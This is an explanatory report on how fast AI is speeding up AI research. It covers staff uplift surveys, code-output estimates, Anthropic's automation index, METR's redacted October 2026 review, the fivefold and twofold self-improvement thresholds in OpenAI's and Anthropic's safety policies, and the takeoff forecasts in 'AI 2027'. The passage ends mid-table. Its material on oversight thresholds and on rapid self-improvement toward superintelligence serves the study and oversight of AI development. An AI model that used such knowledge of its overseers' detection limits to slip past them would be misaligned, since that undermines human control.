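The trend in the answers matters more than the level for measuring acceleration. Respondents estimated their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. If people always exaggerated by the same factor, uplift would still have grown by about half in the first year and be expected to grow by a quarter in the second. But the 2025 figure comes from memory, and the 2027 figure is only a forecast.

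### Counting code

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, but this share is a poor measure of uplift. If engineers take as long to check that code as they would have taken to write it, they save no time. The total amount of code is more informative, and Kwa uses it to estimate how much more research Anthropic's staff get done.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. In a standard economic model, research output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

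This is more than the limit of 2 that Amdahl's law gives when half the work gets no faster, because the law keeps the two kinds of work in fixed proportions. If Anthropic's researchers had kept to those proportions, their code output could at most have doubled as well. They have evidently changed what they do, either by finding useful ways to replace other work with code or by writing a lot of code of little value.

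Kwa's model implies that research output grew by a factor of between 2.7 and 3, whether code replaces other work well or badly. If it replaces other work badly, coding would have become about 23 times faster, and researchers would now spend 17% of their time on it. If it replaces other work well, coding would have become about five times faster and would take up 83% of their time.

The value of the code matters more. In METR's first trial, developers wrote more lines for a comparable task when they could use AI, perhaps 1.8 times as many. If Anthropic's code for a comparable task has grown by the same factor, the real increase in output is about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate falls to around 2. Researchers may also write code because it has become fun. Allowing for such problems, Kwa estimates about 2.5 times but notes that others at METR disagree.

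A more direct approach is to let AI attempt research with a measurable result. One test uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, and METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took people about 16 hours of work. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a strong entry. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) reports that AI agents had made only small contributions so far. This test doesn't require guessing what people would have done without AI, but making one small model train faster is a narrow part of AI research.

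### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, or "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026). More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates, and none was at AL5.

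Claude's contribution may have grown much less than 26-fold in the six months when the share of tasks it led rose from 1% to 26%. A task that Claude did nearly enough to lead in February counts as zero, and a slight improvement adds the whole task to the total. If many tasks were just below that threshold, a modest improvement in Claude could have produced most of the rise.

The index is also a poor measure of speed. If the 26% of work that Claude leads now takes no human time and everything else stays the same, researchers finish the same work about 1.35 times as fast. But Claude's share would also be 26% if people still did all 100 units of work they did in February and Claude led another 35 that nobody would have bothered with before. In that case, the benefit would depend entirely on how useful the extra 35 units are.

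Anthropic bases the index on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate work that AI produced is risky. If newer models rate AI's work more generously than older ones did, the index could rise with no change in the work.

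### METR's criticism of Anthropic's survey

Anthropic concluded in its February 2026 risk report that catastrophic risk from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, mainly because none of 16 surveyed employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, agrees that the risk was very low but finds that the survey did not establish this.

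Survey respondents judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who put the chance at 40% would therefore have given the same answers as sixteen who put it at 1%, even though a 40% chance is a serious risk.

Five people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked them to clarify what they had meant but did not ask those who gave the lowest answer, so the follow-up was much more likely to lower the result than to raise it. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR criticises Anthropic for counting this as a negative answer. In the survey, Anthropic also told employees that their responses were a main input for ruling out a higher risk level, and asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

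Anthropic interpreted its next survey similarly. Of 18 researchers asked about Mythos Preview, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Todd reports that Anthropic expected these numbers to fall if it discussed the answers further with the respondents.

METR's most important objection for measuring acceleration is that AI can speed up research a great deal without replacing any researchers. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the research direction, every employee could truthfully say that it had replaced nobody. METR recommends that Anthropic track software efficiency and its spending on each research input, which would show changes in the pace of research well before full automation.

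### Whether the loop could sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for a self-sustaining loop, about 15% more research effort per ECI point, comes from a condition that multiplies three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of software progress > 1

The condition requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1. The first, the returns parameter, is assumed to be about 1. The second is the proportional gain in research productivity per capability point. The third is about 6.5, which is the 4.5 points per doubling converted to points per natural-log unit. The second must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the condition holds if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 makes Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

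They could not measure that effect directly. Their figure of 9% a point is an average over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers, and Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI now makes engineers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, which works out to 9% a point because 1.09^16 is about 4. An average of 15% a point would require AI to make engineers more than nine times as productive.

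Even if the fourfold figure is right, it describes people's work rather than research as a whole. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 gives a rough idea of how much the need for chips reduces it:

| Source of the uplift estimate | Uplift | Gain per ECI point | Gain per point, allowing for chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | 4 | 9% | 5% |
| Kwa, from code output alone | 2.8 | 7% | 4% |
| Greenblatt | 1.6 | 3% | 2% |
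| Needed for the loop to sustain itself | – | 15% | 15% |

On average, the loop was well short of the threshold. But if the loop is strengthening, it could have passed the threshold on the latest points. Anthropic's staff reported a median uplift of 2 with Opus 4.6 in February and an average of 4 with Mythos Preview about two months later. If Mythos Preview is less than five points better than Opus 4.6, those answers imply that uplift grew by more than 15% a point. Allowing for chips, the gap would have to be less than three points for the loop to pass the threshold. Two informal surveys can't settle whether it has, but they suggest the conclusion could change quickly.

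The other inputs are uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of software progress that range from threefold to tenfold a year. At tenfold, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below their 9%. But progress that fast should also have raised the ECI by about 25 points a year, and Epoch AI measured only 14 or 15. If the value of each doubling is reduced to fit the measured pace, the threshold rises to about 12%.

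The result can also be checked against spending. In their paper's simple model, the extra research effort per ECI point equals AI's share of research spending multiplied by a factor of 0.15 to 0.3. For that extra effort to reach 15%, AI labour would have to account for at least half of a company's research spending. Outsiders don't know the actual share. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) reproduces. The chart doesn't show how this compares with spending on staff and experiments.

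The same arithmetic applies to the investment loop. If chip budgets grow in proportion to revenue and chip prices stay the same, the loop sustains itself once each ECI point raises revenue by about 15%. At 14 points a year, better models alone would have to increase revenue eight- to ninefold annually. Todd's annual rate of 8-fold for early 2026 is close to that, while the 3.2-fold growth of 2024 is far below it. Some of the growth must have come from customers discovering existing products, and chip prices changed, so the loop was probably weaker than the comparison suggests. Even so, on these figures the investment loop was closer to its threshold than the research loop was.

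In a July note published by METR (2026) on an earlier version of the paper, two of its authors call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. The most uncertain link is how much software progress speeds up as models improve, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR later attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. The loop could still be too weak to sustain itself, because AI can cause most of a one-off rise in pace without making the pace keep rising.

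## METR's assessment of Anthropic in October 2026

Much of the evidence that could separate AI's contribution from other causes is in AI companies' internal records of their computing budgets and the scores of unreleased models. METR spent eleven weeks reviewing such records at Anthropic and published its conclusions on 5 November 2026.

### Eleven weeks of access

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team was equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff and had access from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens (the units in which companies sell AI use), which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

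*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a long commentary by thezvi, includes METR's own summary of what it saw. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, records of how efficient its training methods had become, counts of code, and its spending on running AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff on a wide range of topics, except the most sensitive ones. Anthropic declined to share information in a few cases.

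Two Anthropic researchers collected data, ran analyses and gave feedback. METR believes they know more about measuring acceleration than anyone else at the company. An outsider could easily misread internal records without such help, but relying on it means that employees prepared some of the evidence about their own employer.

### Two years of progress in one

METR measured progress on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. dprkay (2026), who redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform*, gives the new trend as 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives about 15 points a year for the earlier trend. At these rates, a five-point step takes about 63 days instead of 120.

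METR said Anthropic "appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks" in the past year as in the two years before October 2025, as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

Press accounts give different ranges around this estimate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives 1.1 to 2.9, while Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives 1.3 to 3. Both ranges come from METR, but they cover different kinds of uncertainty:

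| What the range covers | Acceleration | Days per five-point step |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical error in the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 80 to 43 |
| Different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 109 to 41 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 1.3 to 3 times | 92 to 40 |

The last column assumes an earlier pace of 15 points a year throughout. The bottom row reflects METR's statement that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Commentators sometimes call this range a confidence interval, but METR did not.

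The ranges have nearly the same upper end, so they differ mostly at the lower end. An acceleration of 1.1 would shorten a 120-day step by 11 days, too little to show up in public release dates.

Like other indexes built from benchmarks, the AECI may overstate acceleration on messier work. METR warned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR also thought that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, Infobae reports, which would make any later pace look fast. If a more normal pace were 20 points a year, 29 points a year would be only 1.45 times as fast.

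### Speeding up or catching up

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress and make 1.4 the more accurate estimate. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. In that case, the rivals' scores may exaggerate how fast the field was moving before October 2025, which would hide part of the later speed-up and make 1.9 more accurate.

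The comparison is uneven in any case, because Anthropic can supply unreleased scores only for its own models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record to catching up. If the leading company improves by 15 points a year and a rival that starts 8 points behind draws level in a year, the rival gains 23 points, about 1.5 times the leader's pace, although the best model in the world has improved no faster than before. A follower can do this by adopting methods that others have already proved, but it loses that advantage once it reaches the front.

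Catching up may explain some of the rise over the whole year. It explains less of the rise in the most recent months, when Anthropic was already at or near the front and its unreleased models kept improving.

### What the unreleased models add

The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August–September, and Model 4 in September–October. METR's data also include one unreleased model from 2022.

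Anthropic had already published lower estimates in its system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models. According to thezvi, the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an acceleration of at least 1.5, and the card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave about 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

The figures 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 are better read as successive estimates of one quantity than as a sign that the pace was still increasing in the autumn. They share most of their data, the first is only a minimum, and all three lie within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

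The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the possibility that the company's scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then kept rising at the old rate. The unreleased models' scores lie too far above a line with the old slope. With public models alone, thezvi concedes, one could still argue for a single jump.

They don't rule out a jump followed by a smaller speed-up. On dprkay's version of the chart, which uses only the largest family of models at each time, a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times the old one fit quite well. If the faster slope starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to benefit from the model, the new slope is 1.69 times the old one.

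A year's gain of 29 points could be all steady progress, or it could be 25 points of steady progress and a single jump of 4. If the jump came from moving to a larger model, Anthropic would need a similar increase in size every year to repeat it. Without one, the next year's gain would fall to 25 points.

The result also depends on which models the line goes through. For the Opus models alone, dprkay gets 34.8 points a year since the speed-up began, compared with 27 to 29 for Mythos. The two lines would soon cross, so the Opus models can't keep gaining on Mythos at this rate for long. dprkay suspects that Anthropic has been using Mythos to train the Opus models, which would let them catch up.

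Including unreleased models can also distort the estimate if they are dated differently from released ones. Suppose a company improves by a steady 20 points a year and releases each model four months after training it. If an analyst uses release dates for the older models and training dates for the newest, the last year of the series will contain 16 months of progress, or about 27 points, and progress will seem to have sped up by a third. The effect on METR's estimate depends on how Anthropic dated its older models. It is probably modest, since adding the newest unreleased models raised the estimate only from about 1.7 to 1.9.

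### Why METR rules out training compute

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic has been increasing its training compute all along, but steady growth produces a steady pace of progress, so compute could explain the acceleration only if its growth had sped up.

Each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. If AECI points are worth about the same, the extra 14 points a year would require roughly three more doublings a year, so training compute would have had to grow about 33- to 41-fold in the year instead of the usual four- to fivefold. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute in many areas, and growth on that scale would be hard to miss.

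The size of Mythos may still have mattered. Training a model with five times as much compute as its predecessor is equivalent to roughly a year of normal growth in one step. If the models before it had stayed about the same size for a year, Mythos would only have returned to the long-run compute trend, but it would still have brought a jump in capability. dprkay considers an explanation of this kind, in which Mythos Preview was on the compute trend and Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it.

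Even with training compute ruled out, higher spending could still have contributed to the acceleration, because money also pays for experiments and staff. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. They don't determine how much AI itself contributed, so their result weakens METR's attribution but doesn't contradict it.

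### The guess of 80%

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. The published case rests partly on ruling out training compute as the explanation and partly on interviews and surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose answers METR considers consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though there were signs that it would soon contribute more on its own.

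The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not its share of the research. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, and without AI the pace would be about 1.18. Progress would therefore be about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI. The next table repeats the calculation for other values, assuming that AI's contribution before October 2025 was negligible.

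| Pace compared with before October 2025 | AI's effect if it caused 50% of the rise | AI's effect if it caused 80% of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 3 times | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |

A speed-up of 1.1 to 2.1 times is compatible with METR's outer range and its view that AI caused most of the rise. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi. That is well below METR's central figures but within the 1.1 to 2.1 range.

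Anthropic's staff gave far higher numbers in informal Slack polls. Those who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports. That is double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because making each person faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

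The second reason has a large effect. With a fixed stock of chips, Greenblatt's rough formula converts a twelvefold gain for researchers into software research about 3.9 times as fast (12^0.55). If training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, the index would rise only about 2.2 times as fast. So the staff's number, even taken literally, is compatible with a rough doubling of the pace.

That agreement is weak evidence. If the staff exaggerated threefold and the true gain was four times, the same calculation gives 1.5. The polls also describe October 2026, while the measured pace is an average over the year before, when the models were weaker.

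Some of Anthropic's researchers pointed to causes other than AI. By dprkay's count, METR's report quotes 11 Anthropic researchers, two of whom mentioned hiring. One considered it the biggest factor, and the other ranked it among the top two. A third researcher's "favored interpretation" was a non-AI factor that is redacted in the published text.

### The same break, a year later

METR thinks other causes played a large role when Anthropic first sped up in late 2025. After METR's report came out, the blogger nostalgebraist went further in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on the forum LessWrong.

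nostalgebraist argues that the doubling of the industry's pace in 2024 was really an acceleration at OpenAI, whose models then led the index for a while. Anthropic's models show no such break in 2024. They show one in late 2025, again of about two times, with a roughly straight line before and after it. It is visible in the public ECI, without any unreleased models.

Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, so the two speedups don't combine to make the industry four times as fast. nostalgebraist asks why the break at Anthropic shouldn't simply be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later than OpenAI. No one attributed the 2024 break to AI agents.

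OpenAI's public scores since then fit this account. Its best models gained about 15 points a year on the ECI from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and about 16 from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's researchers also came to use coding agents heavily during 2026, so if AI help doubled the pace at Anthropic, one might expect a second break at OpenAI too. There may not have been enough time for one, because the heaviest use of agents came only in the summer and a model takes months to train and release. OpenAI may also have better models it has not released.

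The objection also reveals a problem with METR's attribution. Suppose the pace jumped to 1.9 times its old level in October 2025 and stayed there. If most of that jump had causes other than AI, those causes must have faded over the next year while AI's help grew by just enough to replace them, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence.

No coincidence is needed if the pace was still rising. Suppose other causes added a constant 0.3 times the old pace, and AI's contribution grew steadily from zero in October 2025 to 1.2 times the old pace a year later. The pace would have risen from 1.3 to 2.5 times its old level, averaging 1.9, and by the end AI would account for 80% of the increase over the old level. A five-point step would have taken 92 days at the start of the year and 48 at the end.

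In this invented case, acceleration continues, but the scores make that hard to distinguish from a single break. A straight line that rises 29 points over the year stays within 2.3 points of the accelerating curve, while Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 on the ECI spans 6.4 points.

dprkay favours something similar, with an acceleration of about 1.5 for much of 2026 and about 2 only recently. But dprkay also warns that the whole pattern may be noise that happens to match what people already expected, since the error bars are very large. Test-makers also react to new models, and developers react to new tests, which may push scores on such an index towards straight lines.

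METR looked for obstacles that would stop the pace from rising further, and saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, training compute, experiment compute or data would hold Anthropic back significantly in the next 12 months. Such a shortage would be a reason to expect the intervals between milestones to stay level. Without one, the loop has room to strengthen. However, METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it is not confident in its current view.

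### What readers can't check

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. The findings do depend on it, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

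Readers can see the AECI chart and draw their own lines through it, as dprkay did, but they can't check the attribution to AI in the same way because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, the detailed description of the data, and the name of at least one rival explanation.

Even full publication might not have settled the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR says that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it. NDTV reports some disagreement within METR's team. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the estimate of a doubling is the judgment of most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

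Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied on the day of publication. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR.

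Naam calls it irresponsible for a company to withhold such evidence when it expects AI to double its pace, and thinks OpenAI has set the standard for openness. thezvi would also have preferred fewer redactions, but gives Anthropic credit for allowing the study at all and suggests that Congress ask to see the full report.

McCandlish's reason is strongest for details of training methods, which a competitor could copy. It is weaker for broad quantities such as growth in headcount or in spending on AI agents. These would help readers judge the 80% figure, and it is harder to see how a rival could use them to build a better model.

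### The August risk report

On the same day, METR published a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about an earlier claim by Anthropic. It compares the public version of the company's August 2026 risk report with a private one.

In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes the private version as less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought that describing the result as roughly two would have been more informative than describing it as less than two.

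On a five-point step, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is about one day. No index of AI capability can distinguish the two, and METR's interval a few months later ran from 1.5 to 2.8. The wording mattered because Anthropic's policy attaches consequences to a doubling of the pace. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

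METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but described the assessment as her colleagues' work. She wrote that, from her reading of their report and Anthropic's policy, the company seems to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish did not say whether he agreed, but he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks, including where it stands under the policy.

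## Setting thresholds and making forecasts from the intervals

OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised in their safety policies to take precautions once AI speeds up AI development by a set factor, which is five for OpenAI and two for Anthropic.

### OpenAI's fivefold threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, it helps them as much as giving each one a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI must then meet a higher standard of security.

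A model reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI would then have to halt further development until it had worked out safeguards strong enough for that level.

OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shortened time, so it seems to have a normal generation of about 20 weeks in mind. The public dates allow many other lengths. OpenAI released early versions of o1 on 12 September 2024 and gave ChatGPT users the full model on 5 December. It announced o3 on 20 December but didn't release it until 16 April 2025. The step from o1 to o3 took between 15 and 216 days, depending on which dates are used, so the shortened time, a fifth of that, could be anywhere from three days to six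 weeks.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the best score rose from 126.2 to 142.7 during 2024. Five times that pace would be about 82 points a year, or a five-point step every 22 days. OpenAI's public models have recently gained about 16 points a year.

The LessWrong post *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* (also published as *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*) argues that this rule would take effect far too late. If "several months" means six, OpenAI could make two and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace before it had to stop (the post rounds this to three). The post also criticizes OpenAI for not defining "generational improvement" or "several months", and objects that OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without them.

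The post proposes that OpenAI halt when METR's 50% time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months. This threshold is definite, but two months of full-time work is about 330 hours, and METR does not trust its measurements beyond 16 hours. Measuring a two-month horizon would first require a large set of tasks that take people weeks or months.

### Anthropic's twofold threshold

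Anthropic made "dramatic acceleration" a separate threshold in March 2025. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, the company will consider its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It will also do so if three things are true:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without much AI help, and twice as fast as the best extended stretch it has seen without such help. An extended stretch means at least three generations of models.
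2. Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
3. If the trend continued, it would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

The third condition excludes a one-off rise in pace. If AI doubled the speed of research but had no prospect of speeding it up further, Anthropic would not have to treat the threshold as met.

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to complete ambitious security projects, keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for threats, test its models' behaviour systematically, and publish the results for outside review. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but won't commit to following them alone.

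In August 2026, Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold, though SiliconANGLE reports that the company was less confident of this than before. METR found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports, however, that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

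In a 10 November filing for its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic said it now considers the threshold met "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", Zinner reports. A day earlier, it had judged with some uncertainty, in a technical document on Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model does not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts both expected and observed acceleration.

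METR's published estimates alone would not settle the matter. Its central figures imply that Anthropic is moving only about 1.6 times as fast as it would without AI, which falls short of the first condition. But the 1.9 figure is an average over a year, so the pace in October may have been higher, and METR's range goes up to 3.

### What a rule has to specify

A rule about pace needs a fixed baseline. If a company compares each year only with the year before, its pace could rise by 50% every year, making it 2.25 times as fast after two years, without ever meeting a twofold threshold. But if the baseline is too early, the threshold can be met with little contribution from AI. Measured against non-reasoning models' pace of 6 points a year, the industry would have passed a twofold threshold in 2024, when AI was doing little of the research. Anthropic avoids this by also comparing its pace with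 the fastest it has achieved without AI.

Zinner notes that in August Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its 2025 speed-up, although it thought AI had helped sustain the faster pace. If those factors raised the pace from 15 to 20 ECI points a year for three generations, the threshold would rise from 30 to 40 points a year.

The scale matters as much as the baseline. Anthropic explains its factor of two with an example in which computing power and software efficiency both triple in a year, so their product grows ninefold. Twice that pace is 81-fold growth in a year. If computing power still triples, software efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which is three normal years of software progress in one. The table extends the example to OpenAI's factor of five. It also estimates how much more productive researchers would have to be, using Ryan Greenblatt's rough formula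 with a fixed stock of chips for experiments.

| Overall pace | Combined growth in a year | Software growth in a year | Pace of software progress | Researchers' productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9-fold | 3-fold | Normal | Normal |
| Twice normal | 81-fold | 27-fold | 3 times | About 7 times |
| Five times normal | 59,000-fold | 20,000-fold | 9 times | About 54 times |

So a company whose researchers get twice as much done is still far below both thresholds. The last row applies the formula far beyond its intended use, but it gives a rough idea of how much higher OpenAI's threshold is than Anthropic's.

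The rule also has to specify which models count. Anthropic's measured acceleration was about 1.7 before METR added the newest unreleased models and 1.9 afterwards. A rule about research speed should include unreleased models and date every model the same way, preferably by when its training ended.

If a doubling has to last only a short time, one outlier model can trigger the rule, but requiring a longer time delays the response. OpenAI specifies only "several months". Anthropic requires three generations for its baseline but sets no minimum period for the faster pace.

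Finally, who does the calculation can change the answer when it is close to a threshold. METR derived a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, while Anthropic had publicly described the factor as less than two. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and leadership decides. Anthropic sends its risk reports to outside reviewers but makes the decision itself.

The difficulty is greater when a company relies on its expectations. Outsiders with the scores can redraw a trend line, but Anthropic has not revealed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish. Anthropic writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

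### How long a doubling takes to show

Suppose a company releases a model every two months and gains 15 ECI points a year, or 2.5 points per release, and then its pace doubles. The table shows how long an analyst must wait to have about a nine in ten chance of detecting the change, using a test that gives a false alarm one time in 20.

| What the analyst wants to know | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|
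| Is the latest score above the old trend line? | 4 months | 6 months |
| Has the pace doubled, or is it unchanged after a single jump? | 6 months | 8 months |
| Has the pace doubled, or has it only risen by half? | 10 months | 14 months |

In the low-noise column, scores typically miss the trend by 1.1 points, about as much as recent record-setting reasoning models do. In the high-noise column, they miss it by about 2 points, which matches the uncertainty in Epoch AI's score for Claude Fable 5. Both columns are optimistic because they assume the analyst knows exactly what the old pace was and when it changed.

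Comparing the latest score with the old trend line is the quickest test, but one unusually large model could trigger it. To find out whether the pace itself has changed, the analyst has to fit a new line to at least three releases after the change. The simulation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it used 60 models a year instead of six.

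Six to eight months is therefore a reasonable minimum wait for telling a doubling from no change. In eight months at the doubled pace, the company would gain 20 points, which used to take 16 months. The wait is longer if counted from when the research sped up, because each model takes months to train and test. Telling a doubling from a 50% increase, which Anthropic's rule requires, could take more than a year.

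Noise is a minor problem for OpenAI's fivefold threshold. A model that gains 12.5 points in two months instead of 2.5 would stand out immediately, so nearly all of the delay comes from requiring the pace to last for several months.

Anthropic allows expectations to count, so it can act without waiting for the scores. It has reason to want this. Zinner reports that on 2 November the company added to its filing that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it happened.

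### Forecasts as gaps between stages

Forecasters also use intervals to describe milestones that nobody has reached. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August, a researcher far beyond any human in November, and a general superintelligence in December. The intervals are five months, three months and one month.

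These gaps measure the speed of *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from automating research to surpassing people at everything. A forecaster can shift every milestone by five years without changing the gaps, so takeoff speed is a separate question from when takeoff begins.

The stages in such a series are not equal steps, so shrinking gaps don't show acceleration by themselves. The scenario therefore bases each gap on an estimate of how long human researchers would need to reach the next stage without AI, divided by the speed-up that AI would provide. For example, if people would need four years and AI makes progress ten times as fast, the gap is about five months. If the next stage would take people 20 years and AI has made progress 100 times as fast, the gap is only about ten weeks, even though the step is five times as large.

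The group's AI Futures Model simulates this process many times with different assumptions. It uses three main stages before full superintelligence:

- **Automated Coder**: the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher**: a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
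- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI**: AI is better than the best human experts at virtually every task, and can automate all white-collar work.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave their forecasts for the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
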